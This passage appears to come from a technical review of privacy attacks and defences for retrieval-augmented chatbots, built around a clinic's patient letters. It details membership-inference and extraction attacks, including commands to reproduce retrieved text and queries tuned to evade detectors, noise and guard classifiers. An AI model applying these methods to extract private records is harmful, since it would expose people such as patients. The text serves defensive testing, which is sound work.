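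Near-duplicates could be another part, though no one has tested this. Suppose a follow-up letter repeats everything in Mr K.'s letter. If the clinic holds both, Mirabel hides the closer match and the model answers correctly from the other. If the clinic holds only the follow-up, Mirabel hides that, and the model has neither letter to answer from. The follow-up would therefore help the attacker tell the two cases apart, whereas without Mirabel it would cause a false positive.

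An attacker could try to produce the same effect deliberately by writing a query that matches some other document more closely than the target. Mirabel hides only the top document, so it would hide the other document and leave the target in the prompt. Long documents raise a similar problem when the system splits them into chunks, because hiding one chunk leaves its neighbours available.

A document's absence could itself be a signal, but this too is reasoning and not a published finding. One flagged query reveals nothing this way, since the retriever returns the same documents as it would if the target didn't exist. Comparing two queries might reveal more. Suppose a vague question about Mr K.'s treatment stays under the threshold and gets a correct, detailed answer, while a precise question about the same fact, which should be easier, gets "I don't know". A clinic without the letter would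 probably fail both questions, and one with the letter but without Mirabel would probably answer both, so this pattern would suggest that something had removed the letter from the precise question's results.

Gao and colleagues already compare answers to paired queries in DCMI, but their pairs wouldn't produce this pattern. The queries in each pair differ by only a few words, so both should match the target closely. If Mirabel flags both, both answers come from the remaining documents and the difference between them disappears. A tester would need pairs in which Mirabel flags only one query.

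### Later detectors

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-CT*, use a similar signal against attackers who try to extract personal details. Their detector combines the gap between the two highest scores with the entropy of the top k, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread. Its formula is

A = α(1 − Ĥ) + βM̂

where Ĥ is the entropy and M̂ the gap, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and α and β are weights. The system refuses the query if A reaches a cut-off, 0.5 by default. As defined, the entropy part is weak. With k = 3 and similarity scores between 0 and 1, 1 − Ĥ can never exceed 0.11, and for the clinic's scores of 0.84, 0.63 and 0.61 it is 0.005. Unless α is large, the decision depends almost entirely on the gap.

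With Llama 2 and a collection of medical dialogues, the defence cut the share of queries that extracted at least one personal detail from 93% to 8% for the strongest of four attacks, and to zero for two simpler ones. Lyu and colleagues do not report how often the detector flags benign queries. Two of their attacks refine queries based on earlier answers, but none is tuned to the detector. Refusing a query, unlike hiding the matched document, would also reveal that the collection holds a close match to someone testing whether it contains a particular document.

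Pallerla, Bhukya and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Defense Orchestration for RAG*, monitor how much queries overlap in wording and how widely the retrieved documents are spread, then switch on only the defences that seem necessary. Running all their defences on every query reduced contextual recall, a measure of how much of the needed information reaches the model, by 41% to 46%. The selective version eliminated the leak from the masked-word attack and recovered much of the lost recall. They tested no other membership attack, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would recognise natural questions.

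In *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks*, Fu, Ni and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble of models and a judge model. They report reducing attack success on RAG by up to 526.3% relative to a baseline. This figure can't be the share of attacks prevented, because that share can't exceed 100%.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often an attack succeeds when hiding is switched on and the attack's probes are tuned against it. Choi and colleagues tested hiding against existing attacks, while Nguyen and colleagues used a newer attack but measured only how often Mirabel flagged it. The 2026 survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists robust retrieval against attackers who paraphrase or reformulate their queries as an open problem.

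### Running the missing test

The tester should build the collection with the embedding model, chunk size and k that the product will use, then run MEntA and the Interrogation Attack with hiding off and on. For every query, the tester should log the target's score and rank, the threshold, which document the system hid, and whether the target still reached the prompt. Without a record of whether the target reached the prompt, the tester could count an alarm as a success even though the system hid the wrong document.

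The tester next tunes the attack on practice documents, writing several versions of each question with more or less identifying detail and keeping those that retrieve the target without raising an alarm. The tester then settles on a method for choosing versions and applies it unchanged to fresh members and non-members. For both groups, the attacker must choose questions using only the document and a local copy of the embedding model, without access to the system's log. Repeating the test with near-duplicates removed shows how much of any remaining leak comes from copies that the system failed to hide.

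Benign queries should include questions that only one document can answer. The tester compares the answers to each question with the defence on and off, because the false-alarm rate doesn't show whether the remaining documents were enough to answer it. At the clinic, that means checking whether patients can still get correct answers about their own letters.

Large collections need a separate test because systems that hold millions of documents often group them into clusters and search only the most promising ones. Choi and colleagues propose computing the threshold from the selected cluster, but they tested only full searches. Documents in that cluster resemble the query more than the rest of the collection does, which raises the mean similarity score and could raise the threshold enough to let more probes through. Scoring every document avoids this problem but can be slow. On TREC-COVID,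 Mirabel increased the running time from 101 to 149 milliseconds per query, mostly because the search software had to sort every score.

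## Testing defences that add noise

Mirabel either hides a letter completely or leaves it readable. Adding noise is a more gradual defence because it keeps every document available but makes each answer weaker evidence of what the collection holds. The attacker can respond by collecting more answers, and the noise also affects the answers ordinary users get.

### Fresh noise averages out

Suppose the clinic's chat window shows a match score next to its best source. In the running example, that score is 0.84 if the collection holds Mr K.'s letter and 0.63 if it does not, a gap of about 0.2. The operator adds random noise to every score it shows, with a standard deviation of 1. That is about five times the gap, so an attacker learns almost nothing from one score.

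If the system draws new noise each time, however, the attacker can send the same query repeatedly and take the average. The average of n scores has a standard error of 1/√n. After 100 answers the standard error is 0.1, so the gap of 0.2 is two standard errors wide. If every candidate document had the same two underlying scores, the attack would improve as follows:

| Answers averaged | Gap, in standard errors | AUC | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
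|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

The number of queries an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise. If the noise doubles, the attacker needs four times as many queries, but every score also becomes twice as unreliable for other users.

Averaging also works on text. Suppose that, with random word choice, the system names adalimumab in 55% of answers with the letter and 45% without it. After 100 answers, the attacker's estimate of that rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the 10-point gap is again two standard errors wide.

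### Noise fixed to the query

An operator can stop exact repetition from helping an attacker by computing the noise from a secret key and the text of the query, so that the same query always gets the same noise. Paraphrases usually add little to an attack, but they help here because each one is a different text and gets new noise. The attacker can then average over 100 wordings instead of 100 repeats.

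Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice*, describe this as the start of an arms race, in which attackers respond to each fix to the noise by finding a new way to ask the same question. Their example is Diffix, a commercial system from the start-up Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Diffix sits between an analyst and a database of personal records. The analyst can ask any number of questions, such as how many men aged 37 live in a certain postcode, and gets back a noisy count for each.

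In the version that researchers attacked, Diffix adds two pieces of noise for every condition in the query, each with a standard deviation of 1:

noisy count = true count + sum over conditions of (static noise + dynamic noise)

Static noise depends only on the condition, so "age = 37" gets the same noise in every query. Dynamic noise also depends on which people match the whole query. *Diffix-Birch* (2018), the developers' description of Diffix, explains that static noise defends against averaging, while dynamic noise defends against an analyst who subtracts two counts that differ by one person. Diffix also withholds very small counts.

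Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, found that the dynamic noise reveals information about individuals. Suppose the clinic put a table of its patients behind Diffix. An attacker wants to learn whether Mr K. has stopped methotrexate, and knows five facts that together single him out. One query counts the patients who share four of those facts and have not stopped methotrexate. A second query also excludes anyone who shares the fifth fact. Mr K. is the only patient who could be in the first count but not the second.

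If he has stopped, he is in neither count, so both queries match the same people. When the attacker subtracts one count from the other, the noise on the shared conditions cancels, leaving noise with a variance of 2. If he has not stopped, the two groups differ by one person, so all the dynamic noise changes and the variance is 12. The noise hides the true difference between the counts well, since it is only 0 or 1, but the attacker can use the size of the noise to infer whether he has stopped.

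One subtraction is rarely enough to tell a variance of 2 from a variance of 12, and repeating it gives the same number. So Gadotti and colleagues added dummy conditions, such as "not retired" in a query about people aged 23, which change the noise without changing who matches. Ten dummy conditions give the attacker ten differences, which are nearly identical if Mr K. has stopped and scattered if he has not.

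The researchers tested the attack on their own implementation of the published mechanism, using two US census datasets, a set of credit-card applications and synthetic phone records. The attacker knew between 6 and 40 facts about each person. The attack first checks whether its assumptions seem to hold for a person. Where they did, it inferred the secret correctly for 91.3% to 97.1% of people, depending on the dataset. It needed a median of 304 queries per person. A version that used at most 32 queries was 91.7% accurate but could target only 55.4% of people. The attack did just as well on a copy of one census dataset with randomly assigned secrets, so it was not simply guessing from people's other characteristics.

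### How Diffix's developers replied

According to Gadotti and colleagues, the developers acknowledged an earlier form of the attack but argued that its assumptions rarely held in the data they had examined. The later version, which uses dummy conditions, checks those assumptions itself. Aircloak then proposed a patch that would remove conditions with little effect on the result. Gadotti and Rocher (2019), in slides for *When the Signal is in the Noise*, objected that this left the core weakness in place and might create a new one. For example, the paper explains that if the system always removes the condition "age is not 15", an attacker can work out that the database contains no 15-year-olds.

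*Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes the developers' later version, in which analysts can no longer write conditions. They can only choose columns, group the values and count, so the dummy-condition attack cannot run. Even so, a malicious analyst can sometimes use equivalent queries on text columns to remove one of Elm's two layers of noise. In the developers' tests, very few attacks became dangerous as a result, and those required unusually detailed knowledge of other people in the data. The developers rate Elm's protection as weaker than that of differential privacy with a low epsilon, but they consider Elm better for users because it needs no limit on queries.

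### What carries over to text retrieval

Noise that depends on a query's wording has the same weakness in a chatbot, where it is probably worse. Diffix accepted only a limited formal language, which its developers could restrict further, but a chatbot has to accept ordinary sentences, and there are countless ways to ask what Mr K. took after methotrexate.

The operator could instead base the noise on the set of retrieved documents, so that all paraphrases that retrieve the same letters get the same noise. But the noise would then depend on the collection's contents, as Diffix's dynamic noise did. An attacker who could tell when the noise changed would learn that the retrieved set had changed.

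The Diffix accuracy figures do not carry over to retrieval systems that return only text. Diffix returns numbers, and an attacker can cancel its noise exactly by subtracting one from another, which is impossible with two paragraphs of text. A retrieval system that shows match scores alongside its answers is a closer parallel, because it also returns numbers.

A tester can check whether rewording a query produces fresh noise by sending the query 50 times, then sending 50 paraphrases of it, with the noise on and off. It does if the repeats return identical results but the results for the paraphrases vary much more with the noise on than off. The tester should then average the results over paraphrases and measure the attack again.

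### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy avoids this arms race by limiting what any attacker could learn, whatever the wording. The definition compares two collections, D and D′, that differ in one document. A system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs T,

Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely any output can become when one document changes, so a lower epsilon means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that break that limit, and the guarantee is called pure when δ is zero.

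For a single answer, the definition has direct consequences for the clinic. Suppose the system names adalimumab 30% of the time without Mr K.'s letter. A pure guarantee then limits how often it can name the drug with the letter:

| Epsilon for the answer | Highest possible rate of naming adalimumab with the letter |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 91% |

Without any defence, the rate was 80%, so an epsilon of 2 for one answer would permit everything the system was already leaking. An epsilon of 0.1 would stop the leak, but it would also prevent Mr K. from getting a reliable answer about his own treatment, because the system does not identify who is asking and the limit applies to him as well. Differential privacy suits facts that many documents support, because removing one document changes little, but it suits the clinic badly because only one letter records what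 Mr K. took next.

A guarantee also covers only the outputs that the designer included in M. For a retrieval system, these could be the choice of documents, the generated text or the similarity scores that the system releases. Anything computed from a private output stays private, as long as the later steps do not use the documents again. If a system selects letters privately and then puts their full text in the prompt, the guarantee for the selection does not cover the answer.

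Protecting only the text can also leave a gap. When Mr K.'s letter enters the top three, it replaces another document in the prompt. A guarantee that covers adding one document to a prompt does not cover that swap.

The guarantee also applies to each document separately, so it is weaker for a person who appears in more than one. If the clinic holds two letters about Mr K. and the guarantee for each has an epsilon of 2, the guarantee for the pair has an epsilon of 4.

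### A cap on AUC

The definition gives a simple check on any claim. With a pure guarantee, the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. The same limit applies to the share of non-members the attack correctly rejects, which can be at most e^ε times the share of members it misses. The best ROC curve that satisfies both limits consists of two straight lines, which meet where the true-positive rate is e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the false-positive rate is 1 / (1 + e^ε). The area under it is

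highest possible AUC = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The epsilon here must be the total for everything the attacker sees about the target. Under the simplest accounting rule, that total is the sum of the epsilons of the separate answers.

| Total epsilon | Highest possible AUC | Most members found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 7.4% |

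With an epsilon of 2, an attack could still have a high AUC while confidently identifying few members. A tester should therefore compare both the AUC and the rate of confident identifications with their limits. A typical delta, such as 0.00001, barely changes the limit on AUC.

An AUC above the cap by more than sampling error means that the claim is wrong or incomplete, or that the test is flawed. The stated epsilon may apply to each word or each answer instead of the whole attack. The noise may cover only one stage, such as the scores, while another stage leaks membership through the answer. The code may add less noise than the guarantee requires. The test is flawed if members and non-members come from different distributions, or if near-duplicates enter the collection along with the target. An AUC below the cap does not confirm the guarantee, because a weak attack would produce the same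 result.

### Three private designs

Two early designs for private retrieval appeared in December 2024. DPVoteRAG, by Koga, Wu and Chaudhuri, uses private voting. It divides the retrieved documents among several copies of the language model, has each copy propose the next word, and adds noise to the vote before choosing a winner. One document can change only one copy's vote, so a little noise hides its influence. But if only one copy was given Mr K.'s letter, the others will outvote it on the name of his drug.

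Grislain's DP-RAG aims to protect the retrieval step as well. Choi and colleagues tested a version that adds noise only when the model chooses each next word and leaves the choice of the top k documents unprotected. Such designs have to spread their privacy budget, the total epsilon they can use, over every word of an answer, so longer answers need either more noise per word or a larger budget.

ScoreShield, from July 2026, protects the similarity scores instead. Razeghi and Rahimi (2026), in *ScoreShield*, add noise to the scores of all the documents for a query and then move any impossible value back into the valid range from −1 to 1. The standard deviation of the noise is

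σ = Δ √(2 ln(2/δ)) / ε

where Δ is the most that the list of scores can change when one document replaces another. A cosine can go from −1 to 1, so Δ is 2.

This formula shows how quickly accuracy falls as privacy gets stronger. With a delta of 0.00001 and an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 9.9, while the scores cannot exceed 1. Suppose the clinic ranked its 5,000 letters by these noisy scores, with Mr K.'s letter at 0.84 and the others averaging 0.40. His letter would reach the top three about 0.07% of the time, compared with 0.06% if three letters were picked at random. With an epsilon of 10, the noise falls to about 1 and the chance rises only to about 0.3%. The noise would have to be around 0.1 for the system to retrieve his letter most of the time, which by the same formula means an epsilon near 100, where the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

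Moving scores back into the valid range does not solve this. Razeghi and Rahimi prove that the correction never increases the squared error, but for a query's list of scores it reduces the error by a constant factor at best. The error still grows as 1/ε², so halving epsilon quadruples it. The correction helps most when a system releases the similarities between every pair of documents, which a chatbot does not need to do.

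ScoreShield's guarantee covers one release of scores. It extends to the ranking if the system ranks by the noisy scores alone, but not to an answer written by a model that has read the letters. An operator could use ScoreShield to protect a product that displays match scores, but would still need another defence for the text.

### DP-RAG's measured costs

Choi and colleagues compared DP-RAG, at a privacy budget of 2, with an undefended system and with Mirabel. DP-RAG's noise reduced the Interrogation Attack's average advantage over guessing from 0.346 to 0.167. It worked better against the masked-word attack, where the advantage fell from 0.365 to 0.016, and against S2MIA, where it fell from 0.144 to 0.013.

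The figure of 0.167 is uncertain because the paper's results conflict. On SCIDOCS, the paper gives the Interrogation Attack an advantage of 0.288 under DP-RAG, but it also gives a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.418, which would limit the advantage to 0.209 if the groups were of equal size. On TREC-COVID, it gives an advantage of 0.174, but the same calculation would limit it to 0.046. A later table lists an advantage of 0.003 on SCIDOCS for what appears to be the same setting. Unequal groups or separate runs might explain the differences. If the Kolmogorov–Smirnov figures are right, the attacker's best average advantage under DP-RAG was about 0.10.

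The cost to users is much clearer. These are the shares of answers that contained the correct text:

| Questions | Documents retrieved | No defence | DP-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5 | 27.2% | 3.0% |
| Natural Questions | 20 | 26.3% | 5.1% |
| Natural Questions | 100 | 31.3% | 2.0% |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 73.0% | 25.5% |
| TriviaQA | 100 | 75.5% | 24.0% |

With five retrieved documents, adding noise removed almost nine in ten correct answers on Natural Questions and almost two in three on TriviaQA. Retrieving more documents did not help, although more of them might then have supported the same answer. With five documents, Mirabel reduced the share of correct answers on the same two datasets by at most three percentage points.

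The mathematical guarantee does not account for much of the protection. A total epsilon of 2 limits an attacker's advantage to 0.381, which is above the Interrogation Attack's average with no defence. Choi and colleagues also tried an epsilon of 100, which guarantees almost nothing, and the attack's average advantage rose only from 0.167 to 0.197. S2MIA's was 0.013 at both settings. The noise, or the way DP-RAG combines its predictions, evidently disrupted these particular attacks in ways the guarantee does not cover. An attacker who adapted to that disruption could do better, up to the limit set by the guarantee.

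### An attack that exceeds the cap

Nguyen and colleagues applied what they call "DP-style output perturbation", with an epsilon of 0.1, to a system running Phi-4. The AUCs without and with noise were:

| Attack | Queries | NFCorpus | SCIDOCS | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation Attack | 5 | 0.756 → 0.518 | 0.915 → 0.543 | 0.816 → 0.487 |
| MEntA | 5 | 0.989 → 0.913 | 0.991 → 0.916 | 0.893 → 0.836 |
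| DCMI | 2 | 0.828 → 0.828 | 0.941 → 0.943 | 0.886 → 0.889 |
| Masked words | 1 | 0.874 → 0.803 | 0.891 → 0.790 | 0.781 → 0.727 |

The noise worked almost perfectly against the Interrogation Attack, but MEntA kept most of its strength with the same number of queries, and DCMI lost none. Testing only the Interrogation Attack would therefore make the noise seem more effective than it is.

A pure differential privacy guarantee with a total epsilon of 0.1 caps AUC at 0.525, which rules out MEntA's AUC of 0.913 on NFCorpus. The paper does not specify whether the 0.1 applies to a word, an answer or the whole attack. If it applies to each of MEntA's five answers, the total is 0.5 and the cap is 0.622, still far below the result. An AUC of 0.913 requires a total epsilon of at least 2.35.

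Applying the epsilon of 0.1 to each token (a word or part of a word) would explain MEntA's result. Nguyen and colleagues allow 100 tokens per answer when they estimate costs, so five answers would bring the total epsilon to 50, which leaves the attacker practically unrestricted. This explanation works less well for DCMI, which uses only two yes-or-no questions. Its result of 0.943 on SCIDOCS requires a total epsilon of at least 2.8, or 28 tokens at 0.1 each, but each answer should need only one word.

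Nguyen and colleagues suggest that DCMI's direct prompt makes the noise less likely to change the model's yes-or-no answer. If the answer had a true epsilon of 0.1, no prompt could have that effect, because a "yes" would have to be almost as likely without the document as with it, however confident the model was. The simplest explanation is that the noise was not calibrated to give that guarantee. The results are still useful as a test of noisy text, but they do not show that an attacker can defeat differential privacy.

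In the example outputs, one of MEntA's questions was whether caffeine was linked to a type of infertility. The undefended system clearly answered that it was unrelated. With noise, the answer became a broken phrase that still contained the word "unrelated". For a yes-or-no question from the Interrogation Attack, the noise changed "Yes" to "according." The system retrieved the same documents with and without noise, so the selection of documents was not protected.

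The Interrogation Attack may therefore have scored close to guessing partly because its scoring could not interpret the answers. The scoring relies on finding "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and the noisy output often contained none of them. A real attacker would notice this after a few queries and change the format or the scoring. Repeating each question would also help if new noise is added each time. Nguyen and colleagues tried neither approach, so their figure measures the unmodified attack's performance, not how much information the noise removed.

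MEntA's score counts refusals as evidence against membership, so refusals may be another source of leakage if they are still recognisable after noise is added. A tester could check by scoring documents on refusals alone and counting every other answer as zero. If that score separates members from non-members, the noise leaves the decision whether to answer largely intact, and the operator would have to protect that decision as well as the wording.

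## Testing whether a collection can be copied out

Unlike an attacker testing for membership, an extraction attacker has no document to start from. They may know only that the clinic treats skin conditions, so they can't ask about Mr K.'s liver test until an answer mentions it. Each answer therefore helps the attacker choose the next query.

In most extraction attacks, the attacker estimates which parts of the collection they haven't reached, writes a query aimed at one of them, records anything new in the answer, updates the estimate, and repeats the process. A question about psoriasis might bring up methotrexate, and a question about methotrexate might bring up liver tests and the patients who had them. In *Walking the Embedding Space*, Jica, Verberne and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on image collections and found that one that learned from earlier results reached up to 5.6 times as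 many distinct items as one that didn't.

The attacker's main problem is getting the same documents back. If every query returned k documents at random from a collection of N, the share reached after T queries would be

share reached = 1 − (1 − k/N)^T

If each query returned three letters drawn at random from the clinic's 5,000, the attacker would reach half of them after about 1,155 queries and 95% after about 4,990. An attacker who never got the same letter twice would need only 834 queries to reach half and 1,584 to reach 95%. Real attackers can't draw letters at random, and they can easily do worse than random draws if their queries keep landing on the same few subjects.

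Extraction queries are either explicit requests or ordinary questions. An explicit request combines text that steers the retriever with a command to reproduce the retrieved text. With ordinary questions, the attacker pieces the collection's contents together from many answers. Explicit requests give cleaner copies but are easier to spot.

### What guides the next query

*Pirates of the RAG*, by Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, describes an attack that uses relevance to guide its queries. The attack keeps a scored list of topics, and a small language model writes a text about a few high-scoring ones. The attacker adds a command to reproduce the retrieved passages. The attack then adds topics from any new passages to the list and lowers the scores of topics that retrieve passages already collected. It stops when every score reaches zero, so the attacker doesn't need to know the collection's size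 to decide when to stop.

The Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA) tries to cover the embedding space. It picks a point far from everything it has already extracted, then assembles a string of words whose vector lies close to that point. The string is usually gibberish, and its vector lands near the chosen point only if the attacker has the same embedding model as the system. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, found that DGEA reached far fewer new documents when the two models differed.

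*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced IKEA, an attack that asks only ordinary questions. It starts with concepts related to the collection's public topic and avoids those similar to concepts that led to refusals or irrelevant answers. After a useful answer, it looks for a new concept that is close to that answer but as far as possible from the last question. The attack did almost as well when the attacker had to infer the topic.

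RAGCrawler also relies on ordinary answers. It builds a knowledge graph (a network of people, things and their relations) and sends queries about the parts with the fewest entries.

The ALDEN attack uses active learning, which means choosing each new example for how much it is likely to add. It clusters keywords from earlier answers to estimate which topics the collection covers, then picks topics that are far apart and gives less weight to those it has visited often. Its queries resemble a user's request but include a command to reveal the retrieved text. *ALDEN* reports that, with Llama 2 and medical dialogues, active learning alone recovered 450 different passages, topic estimation alone recovered 461, and the two together recovered 574.

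The table below shows results from three sets of tests. In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) ran the relevance attack and RAGCrawler on five systems holding 1,000 documents each. The figures for DGEA and IKEA come from Wang and colleagues' tests on 1,270 Pokémon entries, and ALDEN's come from its own tests on medical dialogues. Overlap is the ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A score of 1 means an exact copy.

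| Attack | Guide | Queries | Documents reached | Text copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirates of the RAG | Relevance | 1,000 | 41–58% | 40–56% of documents |
| RAGCrawler | Knowledge graph | 1,000 | 38–84% | At most 1% of documents |
| DGEA | Embedding coverage | 256 | About 297 (23%) | Average overlap 0.92 |
| IKEA | Related concepts | 256 | About 625 (49%) | Average overlap 0.27 |
| ALDEN | Active learning | 250 | 574–636 passages | Average overlap above 0.99 |

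The counts for DGEA and IKEA are calculated from an efficiency score, which is the number of different documents extracted divided by the most the queries could return. With 256 queries and four passages per query, that maximum is 1,024. This score is easy to mistake for coverage, the share of the whole collection extracted. Without a defence, IKEA's best efficiency in the main results was 0.87, on a medical collection of 112,000 dialogues. That is about 890 dialogues, or 0.8% of the collection. Wang and colleagues' statement that IKEA extracts over 91% of text chunks also refers to this kind of efficiency.

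ALDEN's system retrieved three passages per query, so 250 queries could return at most 750 passages. The paper's counts of different passages are within that limit, but its totals including repeats go as high as 1,714, so ALDEN must count some passages more than once per answer.

Studies also rank the attacks differently. In Wang and colleagues' tests without a defence, IKEA's efficiency ranged from 0.58 to 0.87 and DGEA's from 0.07 to 0.41. Qi and colleagues, using a similar measure that counts documents retrieved, got 0.61 for DGEA and 0.25 for IKEA. Different embedding models could explain part of the disagreement, since DGEA depends on having the right one. A tester should run at least one attack of each kind rather than rely on the one that did best in either paper.

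### Four defences in one benchmark

Qi and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark is the broadest comparison of extraction defences. It covers medical dialogues, company emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries. Besides DGEA and IKEA, the researchers ran CopyBreak, which writes likely continuations of passages it has already extracted, and three simpler attacks that steer with random sentences, random tokens or random points in the embedding space. CopyBreak comes from a later version of the paper that introduced RAG-Thief. All the attacks except IKEA used the same command to reproduce the retrieved text.

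The tests covered four defences. Query blocking has a language model reject queries that seem intended to extract text. A similarity threshold removes retrieved documents that match the query poorly, even if they are in the top k. Mirabel does the reverse and hides a document that matches too well. A system instruction tells the model not to reveal raw or private information from the documents, and a summary instruction tells it to give only a summary sufficient to answer the query.

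| Defence | Attacks it weakened | What got through | Measured cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query blocking | All five with an explicit command | IKEA | None reported |
| Similarity threshold | DGEA and the random attacks | Much of IKEA and CopyBreak | Recall falls as the threshold rises |
| System instruction | Most attacks with an explicit command | IKEA | None reported |
| Summary instruction | All six, judged by copied text | The facts in the summaries | None reported |

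The threshold did best overall because many attack queries don't resemble anything in the collection. On the medical dialogues, DGEA's similarity scores clustered around 0.2, and those for IKEA and CopyBreak around 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 therefore removed much of what DGEA retrieved but little of what the other two retrieved. Raising it to 0.5 or 0.7 stopped nearly every attack, but recall (the share of relevant documents the system still retrieves) dropped sharply. At the clinic, a precise question about Mr K.'s treatment would pass with a score of 0.84, but a patient who asked vaguely about "tablets for my skin" might get nothing.

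The apparent effect also depends on the measure. On average across the four collections, the threshold cut the share of new documents among those DGEA retrieved from 60.9% to 24.0%, while IKEA's share rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. IKEA didn't necessarily reach more new documents, because the threshold also reduces the total number retrieved, so the share can rise even if the number of new documents doesn't. Counting the distinct documents retrieved would show whether IKEA reached more.

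None of the six attacks was tuned to any of these defences. The researchers tried one general improvement, making each new query differ from the attacker's earlier queries as well as from the extracted text. This raised DGEA's share under the threshold from 24.0% to 30.4%. An attacker who knew about the threshold could respond more directly by discarding any query that a local embedding model places far from the passages already extracted.

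Qi and colleagues also tested SAGE, a defence that rewrites the whole collection in advance so the original wording is never available. It reduced copying more than the summary or the system instruction did, but they ran it only on the two smaller collections. They estimated that rewriting the emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days.

Attackers extracted more private information per word from collections of short relations, such as "Mr K. – switched to – adalimumab", than from collections of ordinary documents. Gao and colleagues found that reducing retrieved documents to such relations weakened their membership attack, so this format could help against membership attacks but make extraction more productive.

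### Recovering facts without the wording

The clinic's system might refuse to quote any letter but still answer that Mr K. stopped taking methotrexate because of his liver and now takes adalimumab. A filter that checks for copied text would not block that answer.

The benchmark's tests in other languages show that a defence can greatly reduce copying while barely changing the share of new documents an attack retrieves. On a Vietnamese medical collection, the summary instruction cut the overlap between DGEA's answers and the retrieved text from 99% to 13%, but the share of new documents DGEA retrieved went from 39.5% to 41.0%. The model described the documents in different words, and Qi and colleagues didn't count how many facts remained in those descriptions.

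RAGCrawler's results show the same gap without any defence. In one system tested by Coşğun and colleagues, the queries that got useful answers retrieved 84% of the documents, but RAGCrawler copied only 0.5% of them closely enough to qualify as copied. The 84% is an upper limit on what the attacker learned, because the measure counts every document retrieved, including those the answer didn't use.

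Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring the facts themselves. They first tested IKEA against a filter that blocks any answer whose overlap with the documents exceeds 0.5. On the medical dialogues, DGEA's efficiency fell from 0.41 to 0.04, while IKEA's fell only from 0.87 to 0.85. An input defence combining intent detection, keyword filtering and a protective instruction completely stopped DGEA, RAG-Thief and the relevance attack, but IKEA's efficiency was still 0.88. IKEA's designers built it to pass such checks, whereas the other three attacks were not adapted to them.

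They then used the answers to 512 IKEA queries to build a substitute for a system holding 1,000 Pokémon entries. The substitute answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the original system had used the input defence, and 41% when it had used the output filter. Substitutes built with DGEA or RAG-Thief scored at most 3%. The original system scored 94% in a separate test on the same dataset, so IKEA's copy was useful but far from complete.

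Wang and colleagues also designed defences specifically against IKEA. Replacing a tenth of the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones cut IKEA's efficiency on the Pokémon entries from 0.61 to 0.13, but it also cut the system's accuracy from 94% to zero. A detector based on the meaning of queries caught almost all of those from DGEA and RAG-Thief. Against IKEA, its AUC was 0.75, and it caught none of the queries at a 1% false-positive rate and 11% at a 10% rate. A second detector, based on sequences of queries, did only slightly better. These tests didn't include a version of IKEA adapted to the defences.

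### Moderation and simple filters

SNAPRAG, from November 2026, generates its queries without a language model. It replaces tokens in a passage it has already extracted until the passage's embedding is far enough from those of earlier queries. It makes several versions at different distances, sends the most unusual ones first, and adds a command to reproduce the retrieved text. Against a system with no defence, it needed 208 to 997 queries to copy half of a 1,000-document collection.

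Coşğun and colleagues then put Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, in front of and behind the language model. The queries were limited to 2,000 for the first three collections and 1,000 for the other two:

| Collection | Queries blocked | Documents copied without the guard | Documents copied with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-BioASQ | 16.7% | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Mini-Wikipedia | 40.8% | 68.5% | 50.7% |
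| Neural Bridge | 10.8% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| TREC-COVID | 6.7% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SCIDOCS | 1.2% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

The paper doesn't describe tuning the attack to get past Llama Guard, and the attack didn't need much tuning. But Llama Guard looks for unsafe content in general, and SNAPRAG's queries all contain the same undisguised command. A screen built to recognise extraction commands would probably do much better, as the benchmark's query blocking did against similar attacks. Coşğun and colleagues don't report how many ordinary queries the guard blocked, which an operator would also need to know.

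*ALDEN* tests an attack against four simple defences: rewording the query, adding noise to the document embeddings, re-ranking the results and summarising the retrieved documents. Adding enough noise to substantially reduce the number of personal details the attack recovered also made the system less useful. The other three defences had little effect. The researchers left built-in content filters for future work, along with adaptive attacks on further countermeasures.

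### Detecting requests for personal data

RAG-CT, the detector by Lyu and colleagues, refuses a query when one document matches much better than the rest. It stopped most attack queries from extracting a personal detail. But with Llama 2 and 100 queries, the relevance attack still recovered 67 different private passages, down from 212. Across the three language models tested, it recovered between 50 and 67 passages despite the detector.

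RAG-CT outperformed the other defences in the comparison. Against a summary defence, for example, the relevance attack recovered 176 passages, and 72% of its queries extracted a personal detail. A summary can leave out most of a passage's wording and still include details such as a phone number.

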